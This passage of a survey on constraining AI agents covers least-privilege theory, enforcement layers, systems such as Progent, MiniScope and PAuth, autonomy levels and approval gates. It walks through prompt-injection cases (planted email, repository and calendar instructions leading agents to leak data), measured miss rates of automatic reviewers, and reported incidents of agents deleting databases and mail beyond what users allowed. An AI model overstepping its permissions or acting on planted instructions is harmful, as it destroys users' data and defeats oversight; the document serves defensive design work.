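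The condition on groups finds problems that the budget misses. In one of Parisel's cases, a requesting agent writes evidence into a review queue. A deciding agent reads the evidence and records a decision that can give the requesting agent access to a release. Both agents are well within the budget, at about 0.22. But the requesting agent supplies the evidence for a decision about its own access, so the deciding agent may become its confused deputy. Someone who reviewed each agent's permissions separately would probably miss this.

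The calculation takes little compute. With n agents and up to m actions each, it needs at most n(n − 1)m² comparisons, or about 25 million for 100 agents with 50 actions each. A company could run it whenever its permissions change, before the agents do any work.

### What the scores leave out

Parisel presents the theory as a way to screen configurations for review. An arrow is not evidence that one agent has influenced another, that the second would obey the first, or that any data has passed between them. The score is 0.875 whether a finance agent ignores instructions in tickets or follows all of them. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, estimate β in their contagion model from what agents actually did. Researchers could use Parisel's graph to find the contacts worth testing, then run an experiment to measure how much influence passes through them.

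The scores also depend on how someone draws the tree. In Parisel's example, Engineering and Finance both belong to a larger division called Operations. The smallest unit that contains both then has depth 1, and the score for the same two resources falls from 0.875 to 0.125 × 1.75, or 0.21875. Adding this division to the tree cuts the score to a quarter without changing what the agents can do. The arrow remains only because Parisel set θ at exactly 0.21875. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to a threshold chosen for the same tree, and comparing scores from two companies would be a mistake.

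Position in the tree always outweighs sensitivity, because each level changes the distance by a factor of four and the sensitivity multiplier can at most double it. Parisel does this deliberately, to keep the levels in order. But as a result, a pair of the most sensitive resources in the Finance department scores at most 0.0625, while a lunch menu in Corporate paired with a test log in Operations scores at least 0.5. Suppose one finance agent adds new suppliers and another pays them. Accountants have long kept these duties apart because together they make fraud easy. If neither agent has access outside the department, no arrow can connect them at Parisel's threshold, so the group check misses the pair.

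Parisel lists several other gaps. The distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource. The labels cover confidentiality and tampering but not availability, so they don't capture the outage that is the main harm in the false-alert example. The model also doesn't represent time, the order of steps or conditional approvals.

That last gap means the shop's two refund agents would get identical scores, since they can read and write the same things. Despite its name, the theory of least autonomy measures how far an agent's authority extends and has little to do with whether the agent must ask before using it. Parisel supports the theory with a proof that the distances behave consistently and with an example of an invented company that has ten agents. The paper leaves the question of how well the arrows identify real risks to future work.

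### Google's and Meta's versions

In May 2025, seven months before OWASP's list, Díaz and colleagues at Google proposed similar principles: agents should have clearly defined human controllers, limited powers, and observable actions and planning. The limits on powers cover most of what OWASP means by functionality and permissions. OWASP puts approval of irreversible actions under autonomy, while Google includes it in the principle about human controllers. The grouping hardly matters if a company adopts all three of Google's principles, but a company that adopted only "limited powers" would leave out the difference between the two refund agents.

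The word "agency" can also cause confusion because Google Cloud and OWASP use it differently. Google Cloud uses "agency" for the power an agent holds and "scope" for where the agent can use it. The two refund agents therefore have equal agency by Google Cloud's definition but not by OWASP's.

Google's third principle requires developers to label in advance whether each action only reads or also changes something, and whether it involves sensitive data. These labels make the other two principles easier to carry out, because without them a program can't reliably pick out the actions that need a person's approval. OpenAI similarly advises businesses to set boundaries and observe actions, and adds that the controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

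Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is narrower and easier to apply. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data and communicate externally should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. If an email assistant reads messages from strangers, searches a private inbox and sends replies, an attacker can email it an instruction to find private data and send it out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the attack. The developer could accept mail only from trusted senders, keep the assistant away from real data, or have a person check each message before it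 goes out.

Like Parisel's theory, the rule concerns combinations, but within one agent's session. Unlike a fixed list of permissions, it can also take the order of events into account. Meta describes an agent that first browses the web with no access to private data and then makes a one-way switch, losing its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems.

The rule is a good defence against attackers, but Meta says it is not sufficient protection against agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent can change production systems, the ones customers depend on, with as little human intervention as possible. This agent satisfies the rule as long as it reads only trusted material. A coding agent that deleted its own company's database after a wrong guess, with no outsider involved, could also satisfy it. The rule should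 therefore not replace least agency, and Meta itself calls it a supplement to principles such as least privilege.

### The dispute over whether the idea is new

Security engineers have some reason to suspect that least agency is just a new name for least privilege. Researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss AI safety agreed on a version of least privilege in which an agent should have only the capabilities its current task and context require, and these should change as the task does. For example, an agent that can issue refunds would lose that ability while answering a question about delivery times. Díaz and colleagues likewise describe their limits on agents' powers as an extension of least privilege, and give the example of an agent that can't delete files while its task is creative writing.

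*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that established security principles will help secure agents if developers apply them deliberately. Its AgentSandbox design creates a temporary agent for each task, gives it only the personal data the task needs, and discards the agent afterwards. A permanent agent keeps the user's full profile and has no direct contact with outside services. The paper's version of least privilege is not purely static, since any extra right granted for an action ends as soon as the action does.

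Experienced readers reacted very differently to Google's paper. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, which covers security design, gave mock thanks for the principle that agents' powers must have limits, and admitted to being snarky. Willison, a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, thought that confining an agent's permissions while it runs was more sophisticated than anything he had seen before. The two reactions were to different parts of the same principle, the first to the obvious need for limits and the second to the less obvious means of changing them from one request to the next.

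Some of what least agency adds is also old. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that a person has a chance to judge whether the access is necessary. This is close to a modern approval gate. Parisel traces the problem of combined permissions to Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who in 1976 studied whether a program could acquire a right through a series of permitted steps and found this hard to decide in general.

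A sequence of actions can be harmful even if every action in it is permitted. OWASP's definition of tool misuse, which Resilient Cyber quotes, covers an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool unsafely, for instance by deleting valuable data or calling an expensive service too often. The agent that spent $4,200 in a retry loop may have needed every permission it used. An agent that prepares salary reports may need to read the payroll and post in the company's chat, but it does harm if it reads the payroll figures and then posts them in the chat.

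Least privilege can prevent many harmful sequences if permissions depend on what has already happened. The company could block the agent from posting after it has opened the payroll, as in Meta's one-way switch, or allow it ten calls a minute instead of unlimited calls. But "permission" then has to cover order, frequency, purpose and approval, which ordinary access lists rarely record. An auditor with such a list still couldn't tell the shop's two refund agents apart.

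The Singapore principles treat human oversight as separate from least privilege, and they place approval gates and levels of autonomy under oversight. Even the dynamic version of least privilege therefore leaves out part of what OWASP includes in least agency. It also applies only after someone has given an agent a task, so it can't be used to decide whether a fixed program would be enough.

Much of the dispute is about terminology, but permissions that change with the task also raise a practical problem, because something has to decide what the current task is. A fixed rule may block legitimate work that nobody foresaw, while a language model can misread the request just as the agent did and grant the permission the agent needs to carry out its mistake. Díaz and colleagues consider neither approach sufficient alone and recommend using both.

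## Restricting tools, credentials and arguments

Permissions that change with the task only work if a program outside the model enforces them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of how far an agent's access can exceed its task. A coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one GitHub repository needs two read-only tools there. But if the user has connected it with a classic GitHub token, it may have about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, for every repository the user can access.

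### One tool call, step by step

An enforcement layer is an ordinary program between a model and its tools. With a well-designed layer, the agent's first call goes like this:

1. The model proposes a call: list the open issues in this repository.
2. The layer compares the tool's name and its arguments (the values for this call, such as the repository's name) with a policy. The policy allows two tools on this one repository, so the call passes.
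3. The layer obtains a short-lived credential that covers the call. GitHub can already issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions.
4. The layer attaches the token and sends the request. The model never sees the token, and GitHub checks it again before answering.
5. GitHub returns the issues. The layer removes what a summary doesn't need, such as email addresses, labels the rest as untrusted because strangers wrote it, and adds it to the model's context.

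Suppose the agent mistakes two issues for duplicates and tries to close one. No rule allows that, so the layer blocks the attempt and returns the reason to the model, and the agent can carry on with the summary. The layer would also block the attempt if an attacker had planted the instruction in an issue. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented it.

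These restrictions fail if the agent has another way to act. For instance, a layer that checked only the PocketOS agent's listed tools might have missed the call that deleted the company's data. Parkinson and colleagues consider the most demanding assumption in their design to be that every route by which an agent can act passes through the program that issues its credentials.

### Why a rule in the prompt does not restrict access

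Prohibiting a tool call in the prompt makes a model less likely to propose it, but the tool will still accept the call if the model does, as happened in the Replit case.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons not to rely on the model to enforce its own limits. The model follows instructions only with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour against every possible input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision. If a written rule holds 98% of the time, an agent will break it about twice in 100 separate tasks that test it, and an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.

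Training a model to rank its operator's instructions above text from a web page has the same limitation. Surapani and colleagues still recommend this training as a first filter because it reduces the number of bad calls that reach the enforcement layer.

### The five levels

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a system can narrow an agent's access. For the issue summary, they might look like this:

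| Level | What the system limits | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model can see | Two tools instead of 40 |
| The individual call | Whether the current step needs the tool | No more reading once the summary is finished |
| Arguments | The object, recipient, path or amount | This repository only |
| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model | Titles and text, but no email addresses |
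| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent given ten issues can read only those ten |

Hiding tools from an agent is the easiest of these restrictions, but it leaves each remaining tool unrestricted. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they restricted which tools an agent had but did not, by default, authorise each call. Developers who rely on a framework's defaults may therefore get no checks on individual calls.

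Limits on arguments matter most when a task needs a dangerous tool. An agent that pays invoices must have a payment tool, so the useful limits are on the amount and the recipient. Limits on returned data take effect after a call has succeeded. They remove information, such as an address, before the model receives it, so the model can't leak it.

The system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) limits the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text or tool output. When the agent creates a sub-agent, the authority it requests for the sub-agent must fall within that limit. An instruction planted in the text or output therefore arrives too late to raise the limit.

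All five levels assume that a tool does what its description says. If the description is wrong, a policy might allow a "read" tool that also writes. AgenTRIM, a system that Surapani and colleagues discuss, reconstructs each tool's real interface from its code and records of its use, then filters the available tools at each step of the task.

### Where to put the check

An enforcement layer can block only the out-of-bounds actions it can detect, and which ones it can detect depends on where it sits. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then email it to that address.

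- A check beside the model sees the proposed email and its recipient, but not that the idea came from an invitation, unless another component supplies that history. A sub-agent that reaches the email tool by another route avoids the check altogether.
- A check inside the email tool can enforce a rule such as "internal recipients only". It can't tell whether the user asked for this particular email.
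- The email service sees a valid token and an outside address. With no information about the task, it must either refuse all such emails or let this one through.
- A check in the orchestrator can see the request, the invitation and the proposed email together, but it can't stop a call that goes around it.

In general, a check close to the model has more information about the task, while one close to the resource is harder to bypass. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several checks. With the full history, the layer can refuse both calls without detecting that the invitation is malicious, because neither call is part of summarising meetings.

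### Fixed permissions and permissions derived from the task

The simplest policy is a fixed set of permissions for each role. It is predictable, and an administrator can test it in advance. But a set that covers every task in a role is too broad for most of them. An assistant that summarises issues today may need write access tomorrow to fix a failing build.

Even narrow products commonly have more access than they need. *SkillScope* (2026) checked 68,312 agent skills (add-ons that teach an agent a particular kind of task) and confirmed that 6,590, or about 10%, could take actions beyond what the user's task required. Constraining those skills prevented 89% of the excess actions that the paper's tests had triggered, and legitimate tasks still worked.

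The alternative is to base permissions on the task and adjust them as it proceeds. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines the two approaches. Each role has a fixed limit on its permissions, a classifier estimates what the current task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations applies throughout.

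Three systems derive an agent's permissions in different ways. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest set of account permissions that covers the agent's plan. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write rules about tools and arguments, then revise them during the task. Its tests used AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks that plant attackers' instructions in the material an agent reads. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which works out the exact calls that a user's request implies.

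| System | Test | Reduction in harm | Loss of task success | False denials and interruptions | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Synthetic requests for ten real applications | Not measured | Not measured | Simulated users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests | 1% to 6% more time |
| Progent | AgentDojo and ASB | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Little or none | 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval | Not reported |
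| PAuth | 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them | Blocked all 634 | Not measured separately | Interrupted 29 tasks as first worded, none once reworded | $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each server |

The figures can't rank the systems, because each test measured something different.

### Calculating the smallest set

MiniScope builds on OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "Connect your Google account". The user approves one or more scopes (named bundles of permissions), and the service issues a token that grants them.

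The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it expects to make. MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each call, then finds the cheapest combination that covers the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. If x_v is 1 when the system chooses scope v and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is to minimise

cost(1)·x_1 + cost(2)·x_2 + …

provided that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call.

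Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give an agent more scopes than it needs. Suppose scope A allows only the first of two calls, and a slightly larger scope B allows both. The separate choices give the agent A and B, when B alone would be enough. Such overlap is common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations can be authorised through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

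The user approves the chosen scopes, and the agent receives a session token that works only through MiniScope. MiniScope replaces this token with the real credential for each permitted call.

Language models were much less reliable at making this choice. The three commercial models that Zhu and colleagues tested found the smallest set for 70% to 83% of requests, and the two open models did so for 20% to 34%. Models were also slower. Requests that involved several applications took 4.9 seconds to complete without any control, 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds when a model chose the permissions.

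Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to real products and found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that had more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete mail, although its interface only supported reading it.

However, "smallest" is not always well defined. Suppose one scope lets an agent read every calendar, and another lets it read and edit just one. Either is enough to read an event in that calendar, but neither scope contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such cases with numerical weights and doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique. Counting operations gives reading a file and deleting it the same weight, so a company may need to set its own weights.

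MiniScope also controls only which permission scopes an agent gets. It won't stop an agent that is allowed to send mail from sending a message to the wrong person.

### Rules that change during the task

Progent's rules cover arguments as well as tools. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. After reading it, the agent needs more tools, because the task is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can allow messages only to that name.

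A language model writes each new version of the policy, and a conventional program called a solver compares it with the old one. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Limiting Slack messages to one name passes this test. Adding the mail and Slack tools doesn't, so it needs approval. If a planted instruction leads the model to add a rule for sending mail to an attacker, the solver catches that too.

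The reduction in the table came from the rules that the model wrote, not from the solver's guarantee. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing. Without any updates, the model's initial rules cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

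The rules about arguments helped. A simpler defence, which asked a model to remove unnecessary tools but ignored their arguments, let more attacks through and completed fewer tasks. The attacks that still succeeded on ASB mostly used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Progent lowers the attack success rate by fewer percentage points when the model already resists planted instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The tests also provide little evidence about accidents, since every harmful call in them began with an attacker.

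### Checking the exact amount and recipient

An OAuth scope can allow transfers, but it can't restrict the agent to transferring $100 to Bob. A spending limit doesn't solve this, because an agent asked to pay $100 could still pay $499 under a $500 limit. Some amounts also can't be known until the task is under way. For example, a user might ask the agent to check their Citi balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from their Chase account.

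PAuth handles this request in four steps:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software extracts from it the one call that the bank should expect. Chase expects a payment to the Citi account of a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports, if that balance is over $1,000.
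3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that ties the number to this query.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300. Chase verifies Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and accepts. It would refer a payment of $301, or one to another account, to the user.

This test is more relevant to accidental errors than Progent's test is. The 634 off-task calls changed amounts or recipients, used tools the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. An agent could make the same mistakes by misreading a number, and PAuth doesn't distinguish a hallucinated amount from a malicious one.

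The perfect score on legitimate tasks depends on the researchers having reworded requests that were vague or pointed to another document. For example, they changed "Add her to the necessary channels" to an instruction naming two channels. Real users write requests like the original, so 29 interruptions in 100 tasks is probably the better guide to everyday use.

PAuth also requires more cooperation than the other two systems. Every service must run its own model or trust a proxy to run one, and each receives the text of the user's request. The cost is a few cents at most, but each service pays it separately.

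### Access that expires and costs something

Parkinson and colleagues' own proposal, elastic least privilege, would let an agent see how much access its choices require. The agent starts with a small baseline. Its owner sets an outer limit, and the organisation sets a ceiling of combinations that the agent may never hold. Between the baseline and those limits, the agent can take temporary permissions and pay for them from a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

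s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

with one term for each extra permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. With Meta's Rule of Two as the ceiling, s is 1.5 if the session has one of the rule's three properties and 3 if it has two. The system refuses the third at any price.

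Suppose the coding assistant has to fix a build in a public repository. It has access to public issues, which are untrusted input, so the session has one property. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Holding both read and write access uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, because the ability to change a public repository is a second property. An agent that reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for six more and gives them up, uses 93 units, including the effect of a slight rise in h from the second request. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

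In a second scenario, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget blocks a ninth. The ceiling blocks publication even after access to the private code has expired, because the session keeps a record of the access the agent has had. But the agent has access to each repository for 11 to 18 minutes, and copying a secret takes seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure but doesn't limit harm.

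These numbers come from a short simulation whose parameters the researchers chose to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that it works. The paper's central open question is whether agents would choose differently if they could see the costs. In a benchmark that the paper cites, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of 544 scenarios.

### Where task-based limits break

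Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguous requests as a separate problem from authorisation, because even a clear request gets an overly broad OAuth scope. However, a system can also precisely enforce a wrong interpretation of a request. In one of their banking tasks, the user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend", and PAuth's rule picks the first incoming payment of 10.00 among the ten most recent transactions. If two people had each sent that amount, the rule might pick the wrong payment, and the bank would accept the refund without asking.

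Sharma and colleagues argue that a faulty translation will almost always block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match a wrong call by chance. This argument is convincing for random errors, but less so when the agent and the bank's model misread the same sentence in the same way, as similar models often do. Progent has a similar weakness, since in its main tests GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the rules.

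Hand-written policies avoid that problem, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes in writing them, and that model-written updates may loosen them when a tool's result contains planted text. Progent's solver will flag the loosening, but someone then has to judge whether the task needs it.

Harmful sequences of permitted calls are the least solved problem. An assistant that can read a calendar, location data, email and contacts may work out a relationship that no single source reveals. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits how much information an agent may combine during a task. Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling and Noyan's forbidden combinations cover cases that somebody has listed in advance. They also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public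 repository after reading public issues. For combinations spread across several agents, Parisel presents the influence graph as a complement to systems like Progent and MiniScope.

A single permitted call can also do harm if it is based on a false belief. In OWASP's false-alert example, an enforcement layer would allow the order to isolate a healthy server because the order uses the right tool, a valid credential and a plausible argument.

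## Deciding which actions an agent may take unasked

When a harmful action passes every permission check, human review before the agent acts may be the last chance to stop it. Someone therefore has to decide which actions an agent may take without asking.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's abilities and tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised all day, while an agent with many tools has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

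### Four classes of action

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. One way to do this is to put each action in one of four classes: act freely, act and report, ask first, or never act. For an agent that handles someone's email, the result might look like this:

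| Action | Harm from a mistake | Likelihood of a mistake | Can the owner undo it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | Little by itself | Low | Nothing to undo | Act freely |
| Draft a reply | Little while it is a draft | Moderate | Yes | Act freely |
| Move a newsletter to the bin | Small | Moderate | Yes, until the bin empties | Act and report |
| Send a reply | Anything from embarrassment to leaked data | Moderate | No | Ask first |
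| Delete a message permanently | Possibly large | Low | No | Never act |

Deletion appears in two classes because an item moved to the bin can be restored. The owner could split the other actions too. Accepting a colleague's meeting invitation might need only a report, while reading a message that contains a password reset code might belong under "never act", since the code gives access to other accounts.

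Some rough arithmetic helps with borderline cases. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, h the harm if it goes ahead, q the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

p × q × h > c

Suppose 2% of the agent's replies contain a mistake that would cost $200, and the owner catches half of these mistakes when asked to approve each reply. Asking then saves an average of $2 per reply. If the owner's time is worth $60 an hour and each decision takes 16 seconds, asking costs about 27 cents. Deleting a newsletter by mistake might cost $1, so at the same rates, asking before each deletion would save an average of only one cent.

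The reviewer will miss some mistakes, so the expected loss per action is p × (1 − q) × h, where p is the chance that the action is a mistake, q is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and h is the harm if nobody does. "Never act" suits actions for which this loss is still too high. If one permanent deletion in 1,000 would destroy something worth $50,000 and the owner catches half of those in review, the expected loss is $25 per deletion, far more than the freed storage is worth.

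Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts actions similarly in its "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because version control keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to an automatic reviewer.

Sorting tools by hand becomes impractical when an agent has hundreds of them, but models make mistakes when they do the sorting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 label tools from their descriptions. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category of action, using these labels let through 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it.

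### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, named after the user's role. The last column applies them to the email agent:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user asks | Suggests wording on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and work, and the user can take over | Splits the inbox with its owner |
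| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks for preferences and direction | Asks how to treat each kind of message |
| 4 | Approver | Involves the user only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Asks before sending |
| 5 | Observer | Decides everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | Runs the inbox alone |

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses these five levels to rate risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea equipment. Morris and colleagues (2023) proposed another scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they hold that higher levels of autonomy become achievable as models grow more capable. Feng and colleagues reply that a very capable agent can still work at level 1, and that this may suit high-stakes work best.

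Assigning the email agent a single level is too coarse, because it reads at level 5 and sends at level 4. The levels are more useful for describing a product than for configuring it. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify an agent's highest operating level, and that developers should renew the certificate whenever the agent's model, tools or surroundings change. They also point out that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only one approval to cause harm.

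### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

The five governments recommend starting an agent with little access and autonomy and widening both in phases. They recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to widen them and when to reduce autonomy after failures. They also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

Statistics gives a rough idea of how well an agent should perform before it may act without asking. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its replies has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 replies without one. So after 300 flawless replies to colleagues, the agent's owner can be fairly confident that the error rate on such replies is below 1%, and might let the agent send them without approval and report afterwards. That record is little evidence about how the agent would handle replies to customers. It is also no evidence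 at all if the person who approved the 300 drafts didn't read them.

The agencies insist that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent with a wrong belief will often misjudge the risk as well. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test system, and on that assumption the deletion hardly needed approval.

Telling the agent when to ask is not enough either. The Meta researcher whose agent deleted her email had told it to suggest deletions and do nothing until she agreed. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped that instruction.

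The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a human as well when the stakes are high. Approval from several agents will mean little if they all run the same model.

### How people use approval gates

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

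Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the test replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the email example, a reviewer who catches 17% of bad replies saves 68 cents per request, more than the 27 cents it costs to ask. A reviewer who catches 5% saves 20 cents per request, less than the cost of asking.

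The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support its decision to make automatic approval the default. But independent studies also find that people approve much of what they should refuse.

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan compared three arrangements:

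| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model allows routine actions and refers the rest to the user | 10 | 54% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the users, who approved 46% of them. Asking users for approval less often was therefore not enough to make them more careful, at least in a session of about 11 minutes.

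The people who set their own rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Choosing "never" would often have served them better. Every action that touched private data was outside the task, but only 10 of 35 people forbade such actions. No real money or data was at stake, and Yan's design can't show why this group approved more.

Professional developers also report reviewing permission requests with varying care. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, which is a good reason not to take up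 their attention with routine requests.

With experience, some users move from approving actions to watching them. According to Blockchain News, a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching works for a long coding task that is drifting off course, because the user has time to interrupt, but not for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

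### What automatic approvers miss

Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the normal starting mode for interactive sessions. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer with its explanations, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly.

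The review has two stages. A quick filter allows or flags each action, and the model reasons at more length only about the flagged ones. On ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted.

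| Test of the full review | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | – |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | – |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The reviewer also has a limited view of what the agent has done. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it, which is a serious gap in catching accidental errors.

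Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But results from the 1,053 testers suggest that careful review is rare. When both reviewed the same commands, the automatic reviewer stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, which could explain some of the gap.

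### When approved steps add up

Even careful approval of each action can lead to an outcome that nobody authorised. Huang points out that a record of 47 approvals may show nothing about their combined result.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the request doesn't show what is in the file. In the paper's example, an attacker's note causes the copying, but an agent that misread the instruction could do the same.

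They asked 80 volunteers to review requests like this, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
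| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

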